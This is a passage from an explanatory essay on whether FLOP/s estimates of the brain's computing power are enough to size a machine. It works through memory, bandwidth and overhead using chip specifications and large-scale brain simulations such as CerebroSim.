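If F is enough, then by definition a suitably balanced machine running the right program could match the brain. A balanced machine has enough memory for the program's data and can move the data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units supplied. Its peak FLOP/s must also exceed F by enough to cover idle time and wasted operations. For example, if utilisation is 40% and half the FLOPs performed are useful, a requirement of 1e15 FLOP/s calls for a peak of 5e15 FLOP/s.

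The same reasoning limits how confident anyone can be about a real machine. Carlsmith's appendix gives probabilities for one type of program, a model with a unit for each neuron and each synapse in the brain, where each unit plays roughly the same role as its counterpart. Adding these probabilities from the top down gives the chance that each FLOP/s figure is enough for such a model.

| Minimum FLOP/s for this type of model | Probability | Chance that the top of the range is enough |
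|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | about 15% | about 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% | about 45% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% | about 75% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% | about 95% |
| Above 1e21 | about 5% | |

Carlsmith judges overall that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. That is a little more favourable than the 45% here, as it should be, because his judgment allows any program and not just this type.

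Now take an ordinary computer with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s, one without the fantastic amounts of memory that the idealising assumption excludes. If this computer could match human performance, 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough. The chance that the computer suffices therefore cannot exceed the chance that 1e15 is enough, and is usually lower:

- chance that the machine suffices = chance that 1e15 is enough × chance that the machine suffices if 1e15 is enough

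Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough. If it is enough, the reader gives the petabyte machine a 50% chance of having adequate resources and the 80-gigabyte machine a 10% chance. The overall chances are then 30% and 6%. These inputs are invented, and Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much to lower the probability for any real computer.

Multiplying separate chances for memory, bandwidth and overhead as if they were independent would make the last factor too low. A program that stores little probably also moves little, so a machine that passes one test is more likely to pass the others. In the table, going from 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s raises the ceiling from 45% to 75%, but the increase barely improves the chances of a machine limited by memory.

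### The program

All of this concerns whether some program would work on a machine. Carlsmith says the most important caveat is that people may not have that program or be able to produce it. He counts trained models as software, so the caveat applies to neural networks as much as to handwritten programs.

The two caveats call for different remedies. A machine with too little memory needs more of it, but even a perfectly balanced machine cannot perform the tasks without a suitable program. A team could also have a suitable program but no machine that can run it at human speed.

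More hardware can help create the software, because training uses computing power and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write. But training takes far more computing than running the result. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOPs per image and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as many. A machine that sustained 1e15 FLOP/s could classify 100,000 images a second with it, but would have needed nearly three hours to train it. A machine that could run a system with human abilities might likewise be far too small to train it.

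Carlsmith remarks that superintelligent aliens could, in theory, match the human brain on a computer with enough FLOP/s, which is little help in predicting when humans will. Similarly, according to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a single graphics processor might eventually run a human-level system, but the earliest such systems could need the largest clusters in the world.

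### Why forecasters still want the idealised figure

Estimating F is useful despite these gaps, as the forecast that needed Carlsmith's figures shows. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the approach as treating computing as a key bottleneck to progress. The approach does not depend on what any particular machine can do.

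Cotra starts from a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and raises it to 1e16 for the AI system, to allow for how sophisticated neural network designs were in 2020. Cotra expresses the AI system's figure in FLOPs per "subjective second", the computation the system uses to do what a person would do in a second.

The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra expects that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough to match human speed. This gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOPs per parameter per second, so a system running at 1e16 FLOP/s would have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra centres the estimate on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

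The number of parameters then helps to determine how much training the system needs:

- training FLOPs = FLOPs per subjective second × subjective seconds per horizon × number of horizons

A horizon is, roughly, how long the system must act before it can learn how well it did. The number of horizons required grows with the number of parameters, following a rule based on experiments with smaller networks. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty. The resulting median estimates range from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOPs. At 1e16 FLOPs per subjective second, even 1e31 FLOPs equals about 30 million years of experience.

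This calculation leaves out memory and bandwidth because its result is an amount of arithmetic, but they affect what that arithmetic costs. Cotra's forecast of affordability combines the price of a FLOP, the amount that someone would spend and the rate at which algorithms improve. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the price assumes that hardware achieves about a third of its peak speed, so a dollar that would buy 3e17 FLOPs at peak counts as buying 1e17. Much of the shortfall comes from time spent waiting for memory, so this assumption partly undoes the idealisation Carlsmith made in the brain estimate.

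A threefold change in price matters little to this forecast. Cotra assumes that the FLOPs a dollar buys double every 2.5 years, so cheaper hardware alone would make up a factor of three in about four years, and sooner if algorithms and budgets also improve. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that the model's estimates of training computation span about 22 orders of magnitude, while a factor of three is only about half an order of magnitude. But for someone with a single machine, a factor of three could determine whether a program keeps up with a person.

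The correction for utilisation has limits, though. *Transformative AI and Compute* warns that FLOPs per dollar measure only a computer's logic and leave out its memory and interconnect. The utilisation figure of one third is also a guess about how well a future system would suit its hardware. Cotra's system, with 3e14 parameters at two bytes each, would occupy 6e14 bytes, the memory of 7,500 of the 80-gigabyte machines, and its utilisation would depend heavily on the links between them. For systems that already exist, researchers can often measure utilisation instead. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) collected training times, hardware and utilisation for 276 models, where the original publications gave them.

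A wrong growth rate adds to the forecast's error every year, unlike a wrong utilisation figure, which shifts the forecast only once. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox checked Cotra's forecasts against data from 2020 to 2025 and found that they underestimated the annual growth in effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms).

### Machines said to rival the brain

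Public claims about computers and brains often skip one of these steps. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Ray Kurzweil predicts that within about twenty years, a thousand dollars of computing will equal the brain's 20 million billion (2e16) calculations per second. He says that whether we will have the software is the more controversial question, but he treats the hardware question as one of calculations per second. He does not show that a thousand-dollar computer would also have enough memory and could move data quickly enough to sustain that rate.

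More recently, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that 1e14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI requires, and notes that a gaming processor, the NVIDIA RTX 4090, performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s. The essay discusses memory separately, so it avoids Kurzweil's omission. The remaining problem is that the brain's activity is sparse, while graphics processors are built for dense arithmetic. If 1e14 is as generous as the essay suggests, the margin might cover the resulting loss of efficiency, but someone would have to show that for a particular program.

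The claim about DeepSouth is stated in synaptic operations rather than FLOP. In December 2023, Western Sydney University's *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built* announced that the machine, designed to simulate networks of spiking neurons, would perform 228 trillion (2.28e14) synaptic operations per second, "rivalling the estimated rate of operations in the human brain". This is reasonable as a comparison of rates, since Carlsmith's inputs imply 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. Hardware built for spikes may also avoid some of the overhead that ordinary processors would have.

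But a computer that matches the brain's rate of synaptic operations would also need the right connections, weights and neuron models to do what the brain does with those operations. Together these make up the program, and the announcement does not describe one that performs human tasks. The announcement also estimates the brain's computing power at an exaflop (1e18 mathematical operations per second), about 4,400 times the synaptic figure. Both numbers could be right only if each synaptic operation were equivalent to about 4,400 mathematical ones, but Carlsmith allows at most 100.

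Reports left out more of the qualifications as the news spread. The Conversation's *A new supercomputer aims to closely mimic the human brain* gave the speed as 228 trillion operations per second, without the word "synaptic", and The Debrief's headline, *World's first supercomputer that will rival the human brain to be unleashed*, gave no rate. A reader who took the 228 trillion operations for FLOPs would have to conclude that two V100s, which together reach about the same rate, also rival the brain.

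## Adding memory and bandwidth to a brain estimate

The simplest way to add memory and bandwidth to a FLOP/s estimate is to calculate how many chips each requirement would take alone. The machine needs at least the largest of these numbers of chips. The requirement that sets this number is the binding one, because adding more of the other resources would not help meet it.

This example uses Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, a program that stores one byte for each of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and the V100 chip. Carlsmith rounds the V100's specifications to 1e14 FLOP/s, 3e10 bytes of memory and 1e12 bytes per second of memory bandwidth.

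### Arithmetic and storage

The arithmetic requires 1e15 ÷ 1e14 = 10 chips. Storage requires 1e14 ÷ 3e10, or about 3,300 chips, at the lower synapse count and about 33,000 at the higher one. Carlsmith rounds these to 3,000 and 30,000. The machine therefore needs 330 to 3,300 times as many chips as the arithmetic alone would require. At the lower synapse count, the chips would have a combined peak of 3.3e17 FLOP/s, and the program would use 0.3% of it.

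One byte covers only a synapse's weight. With addresses included, at Fiala's 16 bytes per synapse, storage would take 53,000 to 530,000 V100s.

The neurons themselves add little to the memory requirement. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the Izhikevich model, a simple set of equations for a spiking neuron, which tracks two changing variables. At four bytes per variable, 1e11 neurons need 8e11 bytes, or the memory of 27 V100s. Synapses also take up most of the memory in simulations that use NEST, a standard program for modelling networks of neurons, according to *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight* (2021). Synapses outnumber neurons by about 10,000 to one in the mammalian neocortex, so storing even a small record for each synapse takes a lot of memory.

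### The roofline rule

How much bandwidth the program needs depends on its arithmetic intensity (FLOPs per byte moved). Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the standard formula, called the roofline:

- attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

This is NVIDIA's timing model expressed as a rate instead of a time. On a graph, attainable FLOP/s rise with intensity until they reach the peak, then stay level. They level off at an intensity equal to peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth, which for a V100 is 100 FLOPs per byte with Carlsmith's rounded figures and 139 with NVIDIA's more exact ones.

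For a program that needs 1e15 FLOP/s, the rule gives these results:

- At 1 FLOP per byte, each V100 reaches 1e12 FLOP/s, 1% of its peak, and the program needs 1,000 chips.
- At 10 FLOPs per byte, each reaches 10% of its peak, and the program needs 100 chips.
- At 100 FLOPs per byte, each reaches its full peak, and the program needs 10 chips, the same as for arithmetic alone.

All three intensities are plausible because Carlsmith's ranges allow different numbers of FLOPs per synaptic event to give the same total of 1e15 FLOP/s. Suppose each event requires fetching only one byte, the synapse's weight. The intensity then equals the number of FLOPs per event. The 1e15 FLOP/s could come from 1e15 events per second at 1 FLOP each, 1e14 at 10 FLOPs, or 1e13 at 100 FLOPs. The bandwidth differs up to a hundredfold between these cases, and only the estimate's inputs show which one applies.

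Storage still determines the number of chips in all three cases. Bandwidth requires at most 1,000 chips, less than a third of the 3,300 needed for storage at the lower synapse count.

Other memory traffic narrows the gap. If synapses learn, the chip must write changed weights back to memory, which could double the traffic. The neurons also need far more bandwidth than their small storage suggests, because a typical program updates every neuron each millisecond whether or not it fires. If each update reads and writes two four-byte variables, it moves 16 bytes. For 1e11 neurons updated 1,000 times a second, that comes to 1.6e15 bytes per second, the bandwidth of 1,600 V100s. At 10 FLOPs per update, the same work needs 1e15 FLOP/s, the arithmetic capacity of 10 V100s, so bandwidth is by far the tighter limit for the neurons alone.

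Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, showed how much arithmetic intensity affects speed by timing language models on an Intel processor. BERT-Base processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text at once, while GPT-2 generates them one at a time. The two models have largely the same configuration and need about the same number of FLOPs, but GPT-2 took significantly longer at every text length tested. It has to fetch its weights again for each new token, so it does far less arithmetic per byte fetched.

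The roofline gives an upper limit on performance, so the chip counts here are minimums. Real programs often fall well below that limit. Patel and Singh cite an independent test in which AMD's MI300X processor reached about 620 trillion FLOP/s, less than half its advertised 1,307 trillion, mainly because its software was less mature than NVIDIA's.

Spikes also arrive irregularly, at synapses that may be scattered through memory, and such irregular reads keep a chip below its rated bandwidth. If the chip had to fetch 32 bytes to get one useful byte, the program with 1 FLOP per event would need 32,000 V100s for bandwidth instead of 1,000. That is about as many as the higher synapse count requires for storage.

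Storing each neuron's outgoing synapses side by side would avoid this on a single chip. But a neuron has only 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and spreading them evenly over 3,300 to 33,000 chips leaves about one for every three chips. Placing connected neurons on the same chip would probably help, since many of the brain's connections are local.

Dividing the synapses among so many chips also means sending spikes between them. In the worst case, each synaptic event needs its own message. Identifying one of 1e11 neurons takes 37 bits, or about 5 bytes. With 1e14 synapses and one spike per second at each, the messages would total 5e14 bytes per second. Carlsmith lists a V100's bandwidth to other chips as 3e11 bytes per second, so 3,300 of them could exchange about 1e15 bytes per second. That is about twice the needed bandwidth, but this estimate ignores latency and the extra load from messages that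 pass through several chips.

### Updating every synapse each millisecond

A program that updates every synapse each millisecond makes 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second, so 1e15 FLOP/s is no longer enough. If each update takes one FLOP and moves one byte, the arithmetic requires 1,000 to 10,000 V100s, and storage still requires 3,300 to 33,000. Bandwidth requires 100,000 to 1,000,000, about 30 times as many as storage, and is now the binding constraint.

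That factor follows from the chip's design. A V100 takes 3e10 ÷ 1e12 = 0.03 seconds to read its entire memory once, so it can read each byte at most 33 times a second. If a program reads its stored bytes less often than that on average, storage is the limit, and if it reads them more often, bandwidth is. The number of synapses doesn't affect which limit applies, because it raises both requirements equally.

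At Carlsmith's firing rates, the program reads each weight between 0.1 and 1 times a second, far below the limit of 33. Storage would still be the main constraint at 10 spikes per second, a rate he thinks possible. For a program that works spike by spike, bandwidth would become the main constraint only at something like 100 spikes per second, a rate he strongly doubts.

Doing more arithmetic per update would not reduce the number of chips needed for bandwidth. At 100 FLOPs per update, arithmetic would require 100,000 to 1,000,000 chips, the same number as bandwidth.

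### The same calculation on a newer chip

Patel and Singh list the B200, an NVIDIA processor several generations newer than the V100, at about 2.25e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 1.92e11 bytes of memory and 8e12 bytes per second of bandwidth. The FLOP/s figure is for dense arithmetic. Manufacturers often advertise roughly double that figure, assuming the chip can skip zeros that occur in a regular pattern.

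| Requirement | V100s needed | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 1e15 FLOP/s | 10 | 1 |
| Storage for 1e14 to 1e15 bytes | 3,300 to 33,000 | 520 to 5,200 |
| Bandwidth at 1 FLOP per byte | 1,000 | 125 |
| Bandwidth at 10 FLOPs per byte | 100 | 13 |
| Bandwidth at 100 FLOPs per byte | 10 | 2 |
| *If every synapse updates each millisecond:* | | |
| Arithmetic at 1 FLOP per update | 1,000 to 10,000 | 45 to 450 |
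| Bandwidth at 1 byte per update | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 12,500 to 125,000 |

Storage still limits the program that works spike by spike, and bandwidth still limits the one that updates everything, but the imbalance is worse. Less than half of one B200 could do the arithmetic, while at least 520 are needed for storage. The corner of the roofline, which is the intensity a program needs to reach peak speed, has also risen from 100 FLOPs per byte on the V100 to about 280 on the B200. A program with an intensity of 100 could therefore use a V100 fully but would reach only 36% of a B200's peak.

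Patel and Singh put the price of a B200 at roughly $30,000 to $40,000. A buyer who considered only FLOP/s would budget for one, but enough of them to store the synapses would cost about $16 million to $21 million for the lower synapse count and ten times as much for the higher, excluding networking, power and a building.

Machines of this size already exist. Google links its Ironwood TPUs in groups of up to 9,216 chips, each with 1.92e11 bytes of memory. A full group holds about 1.8e15 bytes, enough for even the higher synapse count, and its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 21,000 times the 1e15 FLOP/s the program needs. But its combined memory bandwidth of 6.8e16 bytes per second is too low to update even 1e14 synapses every millisecond.

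Other designs have very different ratios of memory to bandwidth. The WSE-3 from Cerebras, a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, has 4.4e10 bytes of on-chip memory and can move 2.1e16 bytes per second. Five of them would have enough bandwidth for the millisecond updates at the lower synapse count, but storing the synapses on the wafers would take about 2,300. Qualcomm's AI200 card has 7.68e11 bytes of cheaper, slower memory, so about 130 cards could hold 1e14 bytes.

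*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a whole-brain model with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, also identifies memory size, memory bandwidth and communication as the bottleneck, rather than computation.

### How much a brain-like program must store

These storage figures depend on the assumption of one byte per synapse, which is disputed. Some of the disagreement is about how much a synapse can store, but a larger disagreement is about whether a program needs to store anything for each synapse.

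Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely learning can set a synapse's strength. They examined electron-microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In places, a single axon made two or more synapses on the same dendrite, a branch on which a neuron receives signals. These synapses had the same history of activity, so a perfectly precise learning process would have made them equally strong.

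A synapse's size is closely related to its strength, so the differences in size within each group put an upper limit on how imprecise the process is. The more precise it is, the more distinct strengths a synapse can have. Carlsmith cites the resulting minimum of 4.7 bits per synapse, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths.

At 4.7 bits each, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses would need about 2,000 to 20,000 V100s, so one byte is a fairly modest rounding up. The researchers gave no maximum, and their result comes from one region of a rat's brain. A program might also manage with less precision than a real synapse has. *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks* found that simulated networks keep their main characteristics when their weights have low resolution, though this doesn't show that such networks could perform human tasks. Even at one bit per synapse, storage would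 take 420 to 4,200 V100s, far more than the 10 needed for arithmetic.

A synapse can also carry information through its location. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* calculates upper limits by counting the possible weights and the possible places where a new synapse could grow. Choosing among *n* equally likely options conveys log₂ *n* bits. Christiano assumes that a neuron has 1e7 neighbours within reach. If it could connect to any of them, the choice would convey about 23 bits, five times as much as the synapse's strength.

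But such counts apply to an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly. A brain must recover its memories through spikes and firing rates, and the amount it can reliably retrieve may be much smaller. A program that copies the synapses must still store their states, even if the brain can't retrieve all the information in them.

The essay comparing the brain with an RTX 4090 gaming processor argues for a much smaller memory, based on what people know. Its author guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores things that language models also store, such as vocabulary, grammar and general facts. GPT-3 could probably be compressed to about 100 gigabytes, and the author thinks it contains about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That gives roughly one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes (1e10 bytes) for all of it. According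 to later notes to the essay, raising the total to 100 gigabytes makes little difference to the conclusion.

As a check, the author calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 10 gigabytes, and suspects that even this rate is too high. A reader offered the example of Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory who reportedly memorised 9,000 books, which would be 9 gigabytes at a megabyte per book. None of this measures the brain's contents, and the comparison with GPT-3 is especially loose.

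Ten gigabytes spread over 1e14 synapses is about 0.001 bits each, thousands of times less than Bartol and colleagues' minimum. Both figures could be right if the brain stores the same information many times over. The essay suggests several reasons why it might:

- A synapse calculates as well as stores. A piece of knowledge that takes part in 1,000 different calculations might therefore need 1,000 synapses.
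- The part of the cortex that processes vision has many small patches, each of which must learn to detect edges in its own part of the scene. An image-recognition program can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere.
- Synapses sometimes fail to transmit and neurons die, so the brain needs spares.

If 10 gigabytes is enough, one V100 could hold all of it and read it 100 times a second. Arithmetic would then determine the number of chips, which would be 10, as long as the program performed at least 100 FLOPs on each byte it fetched. In that case, FLOP/s would be a good guide to the size of the machine.

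A critic in the essay's comments agrees that the brain's information content is probably far below 1e14 bytes, but argues that this does not determine how much memory an efficient program needs. Compressing information usually makes it slower to use. For example, some neural networks store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but must use all their weights to work out what is at a single point. A search tree uses more memory, but can find one entry among a million in about 20 steps, instead of the million steps needed by a method that has to consult every entry.

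On this view, the brain is a large network that uses only a small part of itself at a time. A program that needed as few operations as the brain might also need nearly as much memory. The critic estimates that running a model with 1e14 synapses would require moving about 1e14 bytes per second, which would take 100 RTX 4090s for bandwidth alone.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI hardware, objected to the edge-detector example on the grounds that many processing units have to run the detector at the same time, and each needs its own copy. The small, fast stores beside the arithmetic units do need separate copies, but the units can all load the detector from a single copy in main memory, so the objection matters more for on-chip storage than for total memory.

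The author replied that if the brain used extra memory to save operations, it should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, and it does not seem to. If the whole brain runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, the tenth that handles language would use about 3e12 FLOPs in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time a thought takes. They estimated that a comparable step of GPT-3 uses 3e11 FLOPs, a tenth as many.

This comparison is weak evidence because small changes in the inputs reverse the result. The critic put GPT-3's figure nearer 8e11, and if the brain needs only 1e13 FLOP/s, the language areas use 3e11. The comparison also assumes that one step of GPT-3 achieves about as much as one human thought.

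Learning may be a better reason to expect a large memory. The critic points out that people learn language from perhaps a hundredth as much material as GPT-3 did, and suggests that the brain's many synapses make this possible. If so, a program that learns as quickly as a person would need more memory than one that only uses what it has already learned. The author expects differences in the learning method to matter more than the amount stored.

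The right memory figure therefore depends on the program. A model with a unit for every synapse has to store every synapse, however little a person remembers. If the program can work in any way, existing AI systems are more informative. GPT-3's weights take up 3.5e11 bytes at 16 bits each, and a model with a trillion weights would need 2e12 bytes, which fits in the memory of 11 B200s. This is a fiftieth of the memory that the lower synapse count requires, though such models do not yet match people at everything.

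The plausible range for memory, from 1e10 bytes to 1e15 or more, is wider than Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. His list of projects that others could pursue includes better estimates of the brain's memory, especially ones that go beyond counting synapses.

### Whether FLOP/s can stand in for the rest

One could still defend FLOP/s as a shorthand. Faster computers usually have more memory and bandwidth, so a machine that meets the FLOP/s estimate might also have enough of everything else. This would work if computers had roughly the proportions of speed, memory and bandwidth that a brain-like program needs, and if those proportions stayed the same over time.

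For a program that stores every synapse, the proportions are far off. It needs 0.1 to 1 byte of memory for each FLOP/s, while a V100 has 0.0003 and a B200 about 0.00009. The proportions are also changing. Gholami and colleagues measured the growth of server hardware over 20 years:

| Resource | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0 times | 60,000 times |
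| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 times | 30 times |

All three resources grew, as assumed in the defence of FLOP/s, but FLOP/s grew so much faster than memory bandwidth that the ratio between them rose about 600-fold. The memory on a single graphics processor doubled every two years, faster than bandwidth but slower than FLOP/s.

In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted this problem and named it the "memory wall". They considered a processor that finds 80% of its data in a small nearby store and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each calculation takes one clock cycle, five calculations take five cycles and require one fetch. Once a fetch takes longer than five cycles, memory limits the speed, and a faster processor doesn't help.

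The 60,000-fold rise somewhat overstates the imbalance, because part of it comes from using shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues attribute a more than tenfold increase in computing capability to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of each number also lets the same bandwidth carry twice as many numbers, so the gap is smaller when bandwidth is measured in numbers per second instead of bytes per second.

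Newer chips show the same tendency, but less steadily. The specifications that Patel and Singh collected for four NVIDIA processors give these ratios:

| Chip | FLOP/s (16-bit) | Memory, bytes | Bandwidth, bytes per second | FLOPs per byte at the roofline's corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12e14 | 8e10 | 2.0e12 | 156 |
| H100 | 9.9e14 | 8e10 | 3.35e12 | 296 |
| H200 | 9.9e14 | 1.41e11 | 4.8e12 | 206 |
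| B200 | 2.25e15 | 1.92e11 | 8.0e12 | 281 |

From NVIDIA's A100 to its B200, FLOP/s rose about seven-fold, bandwidth four-fold and memory only 2.4-fold. But nearly all of the increase in the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth came with the H100. The H200 then added memory and bandwidth but no FLOP/s, and from the H100 to the B200, bandwidth grew slightly faster than FLOP/s. In Google's latest step, from the TPU v5p to Ironwood, FLOP/s again grew fastest, rising five-fold while bandwidth rose 2.7-fold and memory two-fold.

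Designers can therefore change the balance when customers want them to, and demand for chips that run language models now gives them a reason to. Buyers can also make up for a lack of memory by buying more chips, as long as enough memory is available. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which found that a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips began in 2025 and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027.

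A forecast's date can shift by decades depending on which hardware resource it is based on. A single B200 already exceeds 1e15 FLOP/s, but storing 1e14 synapses at one byte each would take about 500 times its memory. If memory per chip keeps doubling every two years, one chip will hold that much data in about 18 years, and the data for 1e15 synapses in about 25.

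## How much overhead human-scale brain simulations have met

The chip counts for storing and updating a brain's synapses assume that memory and links run at their rated speeds, but real programs rarely reach those speeds. Several groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and their measurements show how large the shortfall can be. Some of the most detailed measurements come from CerebroSim, a simulator that a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou described in September 2026. It sustained about 1.1% of its hardware's peak FLOP/s.

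### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim's model has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, a simplified neuron whose voltage drifts back towards a resting level between spikes. The model uses MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each voxel (a small block of tissue) and how likely they are to connect to neurons in other voxels.

The team ran the model on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, about four-fifths of the machine. Each node has a peak of 1.206e14 FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 2.22e18 FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 2.444e16 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of that peak, so a machine sized on the assumption that the simulation would run at full peak would have been about 90 times too slow.

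That is far below LineShine's 80% on Linpack and much closer to its 0.8% on HPCG. It is also about what the roofline rule gives for a V100 at 1 FLOP per byte.

Most of the loss occurs even on a much smaller machine. The team also ran a smaller model on 144 nodes, with the same load on each node, and sustained 2.1e14 FLOP/s, about 1.2% of those nodes' peak. Using 128 times as many nodes reduced the speed per node by only another 9%, or 23% if startup and shutdown time is included.

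The computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds at every model size, or about 49 minutes for the full model. That would be about 2,900 times slower than a real brain if the run covered one second of activity, or 290 times slower if it covered ten, a slowdown that utilisation does not measure.

### Small messages, scattered reads and conflicting writes

When a neuron fires, the program has to send a message to every node that holds one of its synapses. Neurons fire rarely and each has targets on few of the nodes, so the messages are tiny, averaging 357 bytes. Because of latency, sending them one by one would use only about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth.

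The usual remedy is a collective operation in MPI, the standard software for passing messages between nodes. It combines all the spikes into one large exchange and gives the full list to every process (each running copy of the program). Each process then discards the spikes that have no targets among its own neurons, which in a brain-sized network are most of them.

CerebroSim instead sends each spike only where it has targets, and relays it through intermediate nodes that bundle small messages into larger ones. Because a real spike takes time to travel along an axon, a message only has to arrive by the time the simulated spike would, and the nodes can keep calculating while it is in transit. These changes made the whole program 1.59 to 3.62 times as fast as it was with the MPI method. The gain came entirely from software, so measured overhead depends on the program as well as the machine.

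When a spike arrives, the processor looks up the sending neuron in an index, finds its local synapses, and adds each synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's input. The lists of synapses are scattered through memory, and the developers say this stage is limited mainly by memory.

They reduced the time the processor spent waiting for data by storing each neuron's synapses side by side, keeping both the index and the synapses in the fastest memory, and fetching the next synapse while the processor was still working on the current one. Fetching one synapse ahead worked best, and fetching further ahead made the program slower because so few synapses are active at any step that the processor loaded data it never used.

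Writing the results causes another delay. Suppose a neuron's input stands at 5, and two threads deliver spikes to it at the same moment. Both read the 5. One adds 2 and writes 7 while the other adds 3 and writes 8, so the correct total of 10 is lost. Programs normally prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait for the other. CerebroSim instead assigns each receiving neuron to a single thread, so two threads can never write to the same place. Every thread then has to scan the whole list of incoming spikes, but this took less time than the locks did.

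### Memory sets the smallest machine

The full model needs the memory of at least 4,608 LineShine nodes. Nine nodes would reach a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, so holding the model in memory requires a machine about 500 times larger than the arithmetic does. The calculation for V100s gave a similar ratio, 330, for the same number of synapses at one byte each.

Adding nodes beyond the minimum speeds up the simulation, but the gains eventually shrink. The full model ran about 3.8 times as fast with four times as many nodes (18,432 instead of 4,608). A model of half a brain ran only 5.7 times as fast with eight times as many (18,432 instead of 2,304), because each node had so little left to calculate that it finished before its messages arrived.

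These results broadly support the finding by Zanichelli and colleagues that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth are now the main hardware limits at this scale. Memory capacity determines the smallest machine that can run CerebroSim, and communication determines how much faster a bigger one will run it. But because the messages are only 357 bytes, the number of messages is more of a problem than the bandwidth of the links.

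The same limits don't apply to small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Simulators often need a lot of memory just to keep track of where synapses are. In 2013, a team using the NEST simulator ran a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. According to Gizmodo, the simulation took about 40 minutes to cover one second of activity and used 24 bytes per synapse. The synapses alone would therefore have taken up 2.5e14 bytes, about a quarter of the petabyte of main memory available.

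Some of the memory overhead came from bookkeeping. Markus Diesmann, one of NEST's developers, told R&D World that each processor kept one bit for every neuron in the whole network, to check quickly whether an incoming spike was relevant to it. This takes 125 megabytes per processor for a billion neurons, and would take 12.5 gigabytes for a human brain's 1e11 neurons, before storing any synapses.

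CerebroSim avoids this overhead by indexing only the neurons that have targets on the process in question. In a test on 144 nodes, covering 0.78% of the model's brain regions, the shorter index cut memory use to 65.0% of the baseline. The team then stopped storing synapses, which cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline.

The second saving depends on how computers produce random numbers. A pseudo-random generator starts from a number called a seed and calculates a sequence that looks random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence. CerebroSim uses this as follows:

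1. When a neuron's spike is due for delivery, the program calculates a seed from the neuron's identity, the group of connections involved and a few other values.
2. The generator turns the seed into a list of synapses, each with a receiving neuron, a weight and a delay.
3. The program delivers the spike to those synapses and discards the list.
4. The next time the neuron fires, the program calculates the same list again.

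A process then needs memory for its index and its neurons, but none for individual synapses. The developers say the extra calculation has a negligible effect on run time, which makes sense on a machine whose arithmetic units are mostly idle. The calculation consists largely of integer operations, so a FLOP count would leave out most of it.

In *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, Knight and Nowotny (2020) saved memory by generating synapses as spikes occurred instead of storing them. They simulated a model of the macaque visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on a single graphics processor. Storing the synapses at four bytes per weight would have taken 97 gigabytes. With this method, the processor ran the model up to 35% faster than an earlier simulation on more than 1,000 supercomputer nodes.

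The method works only if the synapses are random and never change. CerebroSim draws its weights and delays from normal distributions and keeps them fixed throughout the run. Its developers left out learning because they think there is not enough biological evidence to set the rules for it across a whole brain. If a synapse did learn, its weight would depend on its history, and the original seed would no longer produce the right value. A short seed also could not reproduce the mapped wiring of a real brain.

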